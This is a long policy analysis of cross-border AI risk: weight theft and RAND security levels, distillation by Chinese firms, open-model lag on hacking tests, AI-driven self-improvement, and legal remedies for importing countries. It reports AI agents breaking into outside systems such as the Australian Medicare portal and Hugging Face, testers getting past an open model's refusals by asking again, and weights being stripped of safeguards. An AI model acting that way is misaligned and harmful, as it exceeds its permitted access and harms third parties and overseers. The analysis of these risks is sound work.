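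The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company protects against misuse in three ways: it trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs separate filters while people use it, and looks for abuse afterwards. The last two depend on OpenAI's own systems, so a stolen copy could run without them. The trained refusals would come with the weights, but CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that people who hold a model's weights can remove such constraints.

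The developer cannot withdraw a stolen copy of a model. If someone had stolen Fable or Mythos before Anthropic switched them off in June, the copy on the thief's computer would have kept running.

A developer can cut off criminals who have stolen an account but not the model's weights. According to LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site relaying a Financial Times report, underground markets sell access to leading American models at discounts of up to 97 per cent. Developers watch for such abuse and block accounts, so some sellers promise a free replacement. LB.ua also reports that criminals and state-linked groups break into companies' cloud servers to run their own AI models at the victims' expense. Someone who stole a model's weights could get the hardware to run it in the same way.

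### Three kinds of loss

The developer keeps its own copy and most of its customers, but it loses sales if the thief competes with it. The home country loses part of its lead over rival states. Third parties anywhere may suffer if someone uses the stolen copy for cyberattacks, fraud or weapons. Only the commercial loss falls fully on the developer, which pays for security.

Suppose a theft of model weights would cost the developer $2 billion in sales and its home country another $2 billion in strategic advantage. Misuse of the stolen weights would cost third parties $8 billion, including $2 billion for people in the home country. The home country's total loss, including the developer's, would then be $6 billion. Without special precautions, the chance of a theft is 20 per cent a year. The developer can add three measures, one after another. The money columns show millions of dollars a year.

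| Measure | Extra cost | Chance of theft falls | Developer saves | Home country saves | Third parties worldwide save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic controls | 50 | From 20% to 10% | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Restricted access | 150 | From 10% to 5% | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Isolated network | 300 | From 5% to 1% | 80 | 240 | 320 |

The developer pays only for basic controls, because restricting access would cost it $150 million and save it $100 million. Its government has reason to require restricted access but not an isolated network. Yet an isolated network would save third parties more than it costs, even if we leave out the commercial and strategic losses on the grounds that the thief gains what the developer and the home country lose. With only basic controls, people abroad face an expected loss of $600 million a year. Restricted access would cut that to $300 million, and an isolated network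 would cut it to $60 million.

A theft might cost the developer more than $2 billion if it also lost government contracts or its reputation. If the loss were $4 billion, the developer would restrict access voluntarily but still not isolate its network. The developer might also lose much less if a foreign intelligence service used the model in secret, since that would take away no customers, however much damage it did to others.

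The loss to third parties has probably become significant only recently. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an August 2025 forum post, reports that until that spring AI companies said their models had no dangerous capabilities. By August, according to the post, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their best models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. Their argument that the models were safe then depended partly on keeping extremists from stealing the weights.

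### How secure the weights are

RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels (SL) by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stored only on servers, not on staff devices |
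| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their ordinary operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The levels are demanding because attackers can steal weights in so many ways. RAND lists 38, including stolen passwords, bribery, armed break-ins and a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. Strong protection against one does not make up for weak protection against another.

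The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so hardware that limits how fast data can leave would give the company time to notice a theft. At one megabyte a second, copying one terabyte takes more than eleven days. RAND's experts disagreed about whether a developer could impose such a limit without disrupting legitimate work. They disagreed even more about the top security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a determined superpower. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

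Developers' recent statements suggest they are still well short of it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, enough to protect against criminals and insiders but not states. That is an outside estimate, and the companies' own claims are vaguer. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but cannot promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends levels from about SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do, but does not commit the company to them.

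OpenAI strengthened its protection for Astra with stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists these measures but doesn't give a RAND security level. Encryption makes a stolen file useless to a thief without the key. But the computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so RAND's SL4 also includes confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it.

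Anthropic's policy is the clearest sign that companies commit to less security than they think the world needs. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company recommends measures for the whole industry that go beyond its own commitments, and its security recommendations refer to SL4. But Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One would expect this, because a company acting alone would pay for the extra security while its rivals spent the money on better models.

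Part of the gap may be technical. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would reduce productivity, and it planned to move some systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. It had done less on the physical security those environments would need.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that securing the company's research environments caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI made these changes mainly to stop its models from attacking outsiders, but controls on traffic leaving a research network can also make weights harder to steal.

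### What thieves are known to have taken

RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's language model appeared online in March 2023, and the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024. Both companies also published weights deliberately. The accounts discussed here include no publicly confirmed case of an outside attacker stealing the weights of a leading closed model.

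This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Advanced intruders typically stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. A state that had stolen a model would also have good reason to keep the theft secret.

In the other known breaches, the intruders apparently did not obtain model weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The group could use the model but did not, as far as is known, obtain its weights, so Anthropic could end the group's access.

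In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Someone who steals training methods rather than weights still has to buy the chips, gather the data and train a model, so the danger to third parties comes later and is less certain. But the methods may remain useful for several generations of models. According to a later RAND report, such knowledge is also harder to protect than weights because it is spread across an organisation.

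### Copying a model through its answers

A company can also imitate a model without stealing its weights, through distillation: it sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The imitation may lack some of the original's abilities, and the company still has to pay for training.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. According to MeriTalk, the companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and they extracted billions of tokens (fragments of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. CyberScoop reports that the agencies claim distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies' advisory also describes how the companies disguised their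 requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations earlier in the year.

Distillation requires access to the model's answers, so a company cannot distill a model that outsiders cannot query. The developer can reduce distillation by checking who its customers are and blocking suspicious accounts. Distillation is therefore largely a problem with how the developer sells its service, while weights can be stolen long before the model is on sale.

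The losses from distillation also fall differently. American developers lose customers to cheaper rivals, and the United States loses part of its lead. Importing countries may gain, because several of the companies accused of distillation publish their weights and charge little. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that the US State Department has nonetheless told its diplomats to raise distillation with other governments. Those governments have a clear reason to share the concern only if the imitations are more dangerous than the originals, which is possible because an imitation may copy the original's skills without its safeguards.

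### How long the danger lasts

The case that weight theft harms the whole world is weaker if a model with published weights soon matches the stolen one. After that, anyone can download an equally capable model, and the theft makes little further difference. Moonshot says its open Kimi K3 model trails the best American models overall but beats some of them at certain tasks, CBS News reports. Estimates usually put the gap at months rather than years.

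Suppose the $8 billion of harm to third parties in the invented example builds up evenly over two years. If an open model catches up with the stolen one after six months, the theft adds only $2 billion of harm. Restricted access then saves third parties $100 million a year, less than the $150 million it costs. The stolen model would have to stay ahead of open models for at least nine months for third parties' savings to cover that cost, and for nearly two years for their savings from the isolated network to cover its cost.

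But the harm is unlikely to build up evenly over time. OpenAI initially gave Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. Such a delay is meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. A thief who stole the model at the start would have it while the most flaws were still unfixed, so most of the damage could come in the first months.

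The time limit also holds only if there is a single theft. An intruder who stayed inside the company's network for years could copy each new model. Open models might catch up with each stolen copy within months, but the intruder would always have a newer one.

### Which countries would suffer

A criminal group might sell the weights or post them online. Anyone who obtained them could use them against people in any country, and countries with weak computer security would be the easiest targets. LB.ua reports that Anthropic found criminals trying to use Claude for malicious activity in more than two dozen countries, including the United States, Britain and Yemen. Nearly every importing country therefore has a stake in developers keeping criminals out, which is the purpose of SL3.

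A state that steals a model for espionage or military use would probably keep it secret, since sharing it would give away the advantage. The main victims would be the countries it already spies on or threatens. If China stole an American model, Taiwan and Australia would have more to fear than Brazil, and a country allied with China might even benefit. Biological weapons add relatively little to this danger. The developers said in 2025 that their models might help extremists make such weapons but would not help states much.

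The leading companies appear to be near SL3 already. If that estimate is right, most of the remaining risk comes from states, and moving to SL4 or SL5 would mainly protect the home country and its allies. The home country would also suffer the strategic loss from a theft, so it has a stronger interest in that extra security than in protecting strangers from fraud.

But states sometimes lose control of such tools. RAND cites two cyberattacks from 2017. WannaCry, which spread using a hacking tool leaked from the US National Security Agency, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. NotPetya, which Western governments attribute to Russia, was aimed at Ukraine but hit companies around the world, at an estimated total cost of more than $10 billion. A stolen model could spread in the same way, through a second leak or an attack that went beyond its target. Countries that no state wants to attack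 would therefore still have a stake, though a smaller and less certain one.

Weights can also be stolen in an importing country. RAND's levels cover models that another organisation runs on its own premises, and an analyst at Google told the Financial Times that more companies want to run customised models this way and that attackers will go after them. If an American developer places a copy of its weights in a data centre in Frankfurt, a thief can try to steal it there. Germany can regulate that data centre's security without claiming authority over training in California. Every other country the thief might attack has a stake in how well Germany does this.

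## Whether creating a dangerous capability harms other countries

A developer may raise the risk to other countries just by creating a dangerous capability, even if nobody steals the model's weights and the developer never sells the model there.

A developer that creates a dangerous capability harms other countries if their people are worse off than they would have been had it held back. Suppose it creates a model that can break into well-defended networks. Had it held back, that capability would have appeared only when someone else created it. Whether the developer has harmed other countries therefore depends heavily on how soon others would have created the capability without its help.

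### How others learn from the first developer

A company deciding whether to spend heavily on a new training method can't be sure it will work. When a competitor announces a model with a new capability, the company learns that the capability is achievable and can start working out how to achieve it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and meets less wind. These developers distil American models, adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, and train on the same specialised datasets at lower cost. Ideas also spread through blog posts about promising techniques and conversations at San Francisco house parties, and spies steal secrets or weights.

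ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow in this way. On that estimate, following saves Chinese developers about seven months. The figure is one analyst's estimate of something nobody can observe directly, but it is the most relevant number available because it compares what the follower does with a leader to what it could do alone.

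Much of this copying, including distillation, needs a released model, and companies learn little from one that its maker keeps secret. In ChinaTalk's example, if copying saves Chinese companies six months and American companies hold each model back for an extra six months, the Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from. So some of the harm that people attribute to creating a capability comes from releasing it. This does little to help an importing country, because the release can happen anywhere. If Brazil banned an American model, a Chinese company could still distil it through accounts in other countries and publish the result, and criminals could then use the copy against Brazilians.

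Competition can spread a capability even when nobody copies anything, because a company that falls behind has reason to spend more and test less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but argues that a leading company also spreads good safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says that after a few such messages those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, and points out that Amodei thinks good practices can also spread from a company in second place, though less strongly. If that is right, Anthropic could keep part of the benefit without advancing the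 frontier.

### How far open models are behind

A capability is hardest to contain once someone publishes the weights of a model that has it. Several groups have measured how long open models take to match closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines this lag as *D* − *T*, where *D* is the date an open model comes out and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as well.

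The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, report that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, up from three in October 2025. The lag for any single model is very uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model from April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro from five months earlier. But Epoch AI gives K2.6 an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5, released eight months before K2.6, and GPT-5.5, released three days after it.

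General ability is also an imperfect guide to danger, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking directly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, at four levels of difficulty from novice to expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier.

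The institute then tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released. The institute's headline figure of "4 to 7 months" therefore fits GLM-5.2 well but understates how far V4-Pro lags. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

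| Test | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, October 2025 | Average of leading models | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index, May 2026 | Average of leading models | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
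| AISI, simulated network, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure, the newest in the table, comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. It does not suggest that the gap in hacking ability is closing quickly. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

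All these lags measure how long open models took to match earlier closed models, which may differ from how long they will take to match today's best closed models. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index run by the company Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, as yaroslavvb found, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in April in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that the open model Kimi K3 later beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

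The lags also start from a closed model's release, although the capability exists earlier. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it, but doesn't explain how the weeks were counted. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had kept Mythos from wider release for longer, from February to June. If six weeks is typical, a hacking capability exists for about five and a half to eight and a half months before an open model matches it, and for the first six weeks people outside the company may not know to prepare.

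An open copy can be more dangerous than the original. V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Opus 4.5, the closed model, an attacker can do about 70 with V4-Pro, though each run achieves less.

### What the first developer adds

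The first developer is responsible only for the difference it makes. Suppose a hacking capability does $4 billion of harm a year once a developer without safeguards has it. If a rival without safeguards would have created the capability four months later anyway, the first developer has added at most four months of harm, or $1.33 billion. If the first developer's own safeguards prevent nine-tenths of that harm, it has added about $0.13 billion.

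Epoch's four-month lag measures how long followers take when they have a leader to follow, so using it directly in this calculation would be a mistake. With ChinaTalk's estimates, a follower reaches the capability after about 6.5 months by copying and would have needed about 13.5 months alone. Creating the capability and guarding it well would then add 6.5 months of harm at the low rate. It would also bring the follower's unguarded version forward by seven months, which adds $2.33 billion. The table shows the total added harm in billions of dollars.

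| First developer's own model | Rival would have arrived alone after 4 months | Follower arrives after 6.5 months instead of 13.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 1.33 | 4.50 |
| Safeguards prevent nine-tenths of the harm | 0.13 | 2.55 |

A country that suffers 5 per cent of the harm would therefore lose about $7 million if the follower were independent of the well-guarded developer, and nearly $130 million if it depended on that developer. Good safeguards on the original model remove nine-tenths of the added harm when the follower is independent, but less than half when it is dependent, because they don't protect the copy.

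Which situation is more realistic depends on who holds back. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic alone declined to create a capability, OpenAI or Google would probably create it within months and Chinese developers would follow them instead, so Anthropic's contribution is close to the smaller figures. If all the leading American companies held back, followers would have nobody to copy, and the larger figures apply. This again makes a rule for the whole industry worth more to importing countries than one company's restraint.

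The table leaves out the effect of one company's advance on its competitors. If the advance leads them to work faster from then on, every later capability also arrives earlier. Suppose five capabilities of this kind each arrive one month earlier. At $333 million each, that adds $1.67 billion, more than the first developer added by arriving four months early. Nobody has measured this effect, and Amodei would say that the spread of safety practices offsets at least part of it.

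The calculation also assumes that the harm continues at the same rate indefinitely, but many software flaws are dangerous only until someone repairs them. If a hacking capability caused two years of damage whenever it arrived and then became harmless, creating it four months earlier would also end the damage four months earlier. Other countries would suffer sooner but no more in total, unless they were less prepared at the earlier date. A capability that helps someone make a pathogen is different because no software update protects people from it, so an extra month of exposure is more likely to add to the total harm.

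### What defenders gain

AISI calls the months-long gap between closed and open models "preparation time". Defenders with access to the best closed model can use this time to look for flaws before attackers get an equally capable model without safeguards. If the capability was coming anyway, a careful developer may help other countries by creating it first.

This benefit can cross borders as easily as the harm. The test that AISI and its American counterpart used on Kimi K3 draws on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. When Google repairs such a flaw, it can send the repair to Chrome users in every country, including countries where nobody has access to an advanced model. This does not apply to software that only one organisation uses. Only Services Australia could repair the Australian Medicare portal that an OpenAI agent broke into in June, and it would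 have needed either a capable model of its own or someone to tell it about the flaw.

It therefore matters a great deal to importing countries which defenders get early access. When the US government eased its restrictions on Mythos 5 in June, it restored access for some American organisations while foreign partners still waited. Britain is better placed than most importers, because AISI tests leading models itself and its findings on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 helped prompt international warnings. After a warning, other countries know to strengthen their defences, but they still have to find and repair their own flaws.

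Open models can give foreign defenders the same tools. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, an American company, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. The disagreement is largely about which defenders one has in mind, since many hospitals and public agencies would struggle to use even an excellent free model.

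Defensive benefits can outweigh the harm if an independent rival was close behind. Suppose defenders use the first developer's model to prevent a tenth of the damage in the first year after attackers get the capability, which saves $0.4 billion. With good safeguards and an independent rival four months behind, creating the capability added $0.13 billion of harm, so the world gains $0.27 billion. If the rival depended on the first developer, the added harm was $2.55 billion, and defenders would have to prevent nearly two-thirds of the first year's damage to offset it. People who think the capability was inevitable and people who think the first developer made it possible can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

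Early signs suggest that attackers are gaining from AI, but not that any particular developer's creation is to blame. In IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the British prime minister says the country's cyber security centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The government is treating an attack on its Department for Work and Pensions as one of these attacks. The rise came about seven months after the jump in capability that AISI saw in April, which would fit the measured lags. But the attackers may have used ordinary commercial models, and victims may have become better at recognising AI or more willing to report it.

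### When AI does the research

Developers already use AI to write much of the code for new models. Recursive self-improvement means that AI models help build their successors, and in its full form no human takes part. This process could create a larger problem for other countries than any single capability, because a company might develop several generations of models internally before anyone outside examined one.

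In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also worried by the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months, a group of more capable agents that behave as badly as the ones in that attack could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Most of those computers would be outside the United States, so if he is right, AI self-improvement at a Californian company concerns other countries too.

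Anthropic's main evidence for the speed-up is the amount of code it produces with AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports the company's statement that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its systems, and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years ago. These are the company's own figures, and more code doesn't necessarily mean faster research. Suppose that half the time of a research project goes on writing code, and the rest on choosing what to try or waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project still takes 56 per cent of the original time, so it goes less than twice as fast.

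Computing power is another reason for doubt. ChinaTalk notes that each step up in capability multiplies the computing power needed, and that better code cannot produce chips. Even Anthropic says that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable", and Amodei wrote in November that AI could not yet build its successor alone. AISI describes itself as "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, but warns that capabilities could outrun human oversight and control. A programmer writing in Tech Trenches questions the companies' motives, noting that companies have called their own products too dangerous since 2019 and that the November essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

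Other countries could be at greater risk even if AI speeds up its own development only moderately, without fully automating it. Suppose outside experts need six weeks to examine a model properly. If a new generation arrives every six months, they finish about a quarter of the way through the cycle. If AI cuts the interval to three months, they finish nearly halfway through, and the company may have spent all that time using the unexamined model to build the next one.

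Amodei's November proposals target this interval. He wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. In the meantime, according to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic bars its new frontier models from work on future ones for 14 days, except for safety research. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and will make up part of the lost time. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company can confirm the original date. Anthropic alone also decides which research counts as safety work.

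Critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" rather than slow it down. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, fears that rules written for a few rich developers would shut out everyone else, and that nobody would supervise the officials with power to stop a model. Le Pogam's second objection is stronger for people in other countries, because those officials would answer to American voters.

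A US limit on the pace of AI development might still protect other countries without a treaty. ChinaTalk expects that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have less American work to copy, rather than continue at the same rate and take the lead, as critics usually argue. It does expect limits on American companies' computing power to shrink those companies' lead. If ChinaTalk is right, importing countries would have more time to prepare for the risks from both American and Chinese AI. But they would also wait longer for better medicine and for tools to defend their own systems.

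Amodei would like the limit to become international eventually. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he compares an international limit to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and calls it just at the edge of what is possible. Neither the American nor the Chinese government, the two that matter most, has welcomed the idea. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump answered the September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

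Without such an agreement, people abroad depend on what the companies let outsiders see. Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its own staff have. It says it may remove sensitive information from their reports, but will not remove findings just because they are unfavourable. thezvi thinks the companies have not fully kept this promise, because they also want to protect their trade secrets. If a foreign government has no evaluators inside the company, those reports may be its only independent account of a model that has never been released but is already helping to build the next one.

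## What importing countries may demand and have begun to demand

A government that wants foreign AI laboratories to work more safely can argue that international law obliges their home countries to supervise them, or it can set conditions for access to its market. No court has tested either approach for AI. The European Union has passed a law that sets such conditions, Australia has announced one, and Britain is considering legislation while it seeks an international agreement.

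### The home country's duty of care

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States sent the dispute to a tribunal, which ruled in 1941 that a state must not let fumes from its territory injure another state, provided the case is of "serious consequence" and the evidence is "clear and convincing". The tribunal also capped the sulphur the smelter could release each hour, with caps that varied by season and weather. The caps were a process standard imposed on a Canadian smelter to protect American farmers, but the tribunal could impose them only because Canada had agreed to arbitration.

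The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, stated the duty more generally in 2001. Its articles cover lawful activities that risk significant harm across a border, even if the risk is only a small chance of disaster. The home state should take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm, require prior authorisation for the activity, assess the risk and warn the countries likely to be affected. It may withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security. Governments have never turned the articles into a treaty. But in a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that customary law already requires every state to take due care to prevent significant harm to the environment, including by regulating private companies.

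To invoke this duty over AI, Australia would have to show that American AI development had caused or risked significant harm, that the US government knew or should have known, and that it neglected precautions a careful government would have taken. The Medicare break-in would be a poor first case, since Australia's deputy prime minister called its impact relatively minor. If Australia argued from the risk of disaster instead, it would need evidence of how likely the disaster is. The 2001 articles also cover only harm through "physical consequences", such as fumes or floodwater, and it is debatable whether a computer break-in qualifies.

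The United States could reply that it has acted. In mid-October its standards institute (NIST), its cyber defence agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency published recommended practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the document is mainly for organisations that train or test agents and leaves out the outsiders whose systems the agents enter. He counts roughly 30 cases disclosed by four developers between July and October, says about half reached an outside party, and thinks the true total is above 80. His company has an interest in alarming potential victims, but the omission he describes matters to importing countries because their agencies and firms are among those outsiders.

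Australia would also struggle to find a court. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both governments accept its authority. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has no general acceptance in place. Governments also disagree about whether the duty of due care binds them when the harm travels through computer networks. Britain said in 2021 that states' practice did not yet establish such a rule, so it would now find it awkward to rely on one against the United States.

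### Refusing an import because of how a company made it

Stewart wrote in 1993, before the World Trade Organization existed, that trade measures against foreign production methods were probably illegal. The organization's appeals body changed the legal position in 1998. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not require their trawlers to use a device that lets sea turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained that their shrimp were the same as anyone else's.

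The appeals body accepted that a country could in principle restrict imports on such grounds to conserve natural resources. It noted a "sufficient nexus" between the turtles and the United States, because the turtles migrate through American waters, but left open whether a country always needs such a link. The United States still lost, because it had negotiated seriously with some countries and not others, and had in effect demanded that other countries copy its programme. It then offered talks to the complaining countries and agreed to accept other programmes that protected turtles equally well. In 2001 the appeals body upheld the revised ban against a challenge from Malaysia.

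A country that imports AI could follow the same steps. It could show its link to the harm by pointing to a break-in by an agent in training, or to good evidence that one was likely. It would have to treat every supplier alike, try to negotiate first, and accept safety measures that differed from its own but worked as well. A country with no advanced AI developers of its own would be hard to accuse of protecting a local industry.

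However, most customers use AI over the internet, so trade lawyers would probably treat it as a service. The WTO's agreement on services has exceptions for public order, human life and health, and security, but not for natural resources, the exception the United States relied on in the shrimp case. A country's duty to open its market also depends on which services it has listed. In 2005 the WTO's appeals body accepted in principle that the United States could bar foreign online gambling to protect public morals and order, but found fault with how American law treated betting on horse races. That dispute was about the service itself, so it does not settle whether a country may refuse a harmless service because of how its supplier trains models. A WTO panel could still hear such a case, but the appeals body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.

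### Australia's six duties

On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for AI companies "when operating in Australia", as The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) puts it. The law firm Piper Alderman sets out the plan in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies that build the most advanced models would have to:

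- keep security controls in place through all stages of development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- let independent experts evaluate the models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- publish a safety and security framework and follow it;
- adapt to new standards as the technology changes.

The first duty covers development, and the leading developers train their models abroad, so it is a process standard for foreign laboratories. The duties would also bind companies, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend for American law. OpenAI sells ChatGPT in Australia, so the government could apply the duties to an agent that OpenAI never meant to sell. They would then cover cases like the Medicare agent, which fell outside every Australian product rule.

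A company with no business in Australia would remain outside the rules. A Chinese developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to download without opening an office or signing a customer in Australia. Whether it "operates" there would depend on a definition the government has yet to write. Piper Alderman lists other open questions, including how much computing power or revenue would bring a company under the rules, what counts as a serious risk, how fast "rapidly" is, and whether directors could face penalties.

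The Australian government has not published a bill. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* relays a report by ABC, the public broadcaster, that the government had aimed to introduce legislation by the end of the year and expected it to pass in early 2027. But on the day of the announcement, the government gave no date for introducing the bill, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The government says the framework should build trust and attract investment. A government that wants AI companies to invest will hesitate to exclude them, which makes its threat to do so less believable.

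A new regulator would enforce the duties, and the existing AI Safety Institute would run the evaluations. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to do this work.

### The rapid review and a new offence

The Australian government also released 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare break-in and accepted all of them. The review recommended that agencies consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and of break-ins by AI agents. It also proposed exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and security flaws, reforming the criminal law, and working more closely with the leading developers. The full review remains secret, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

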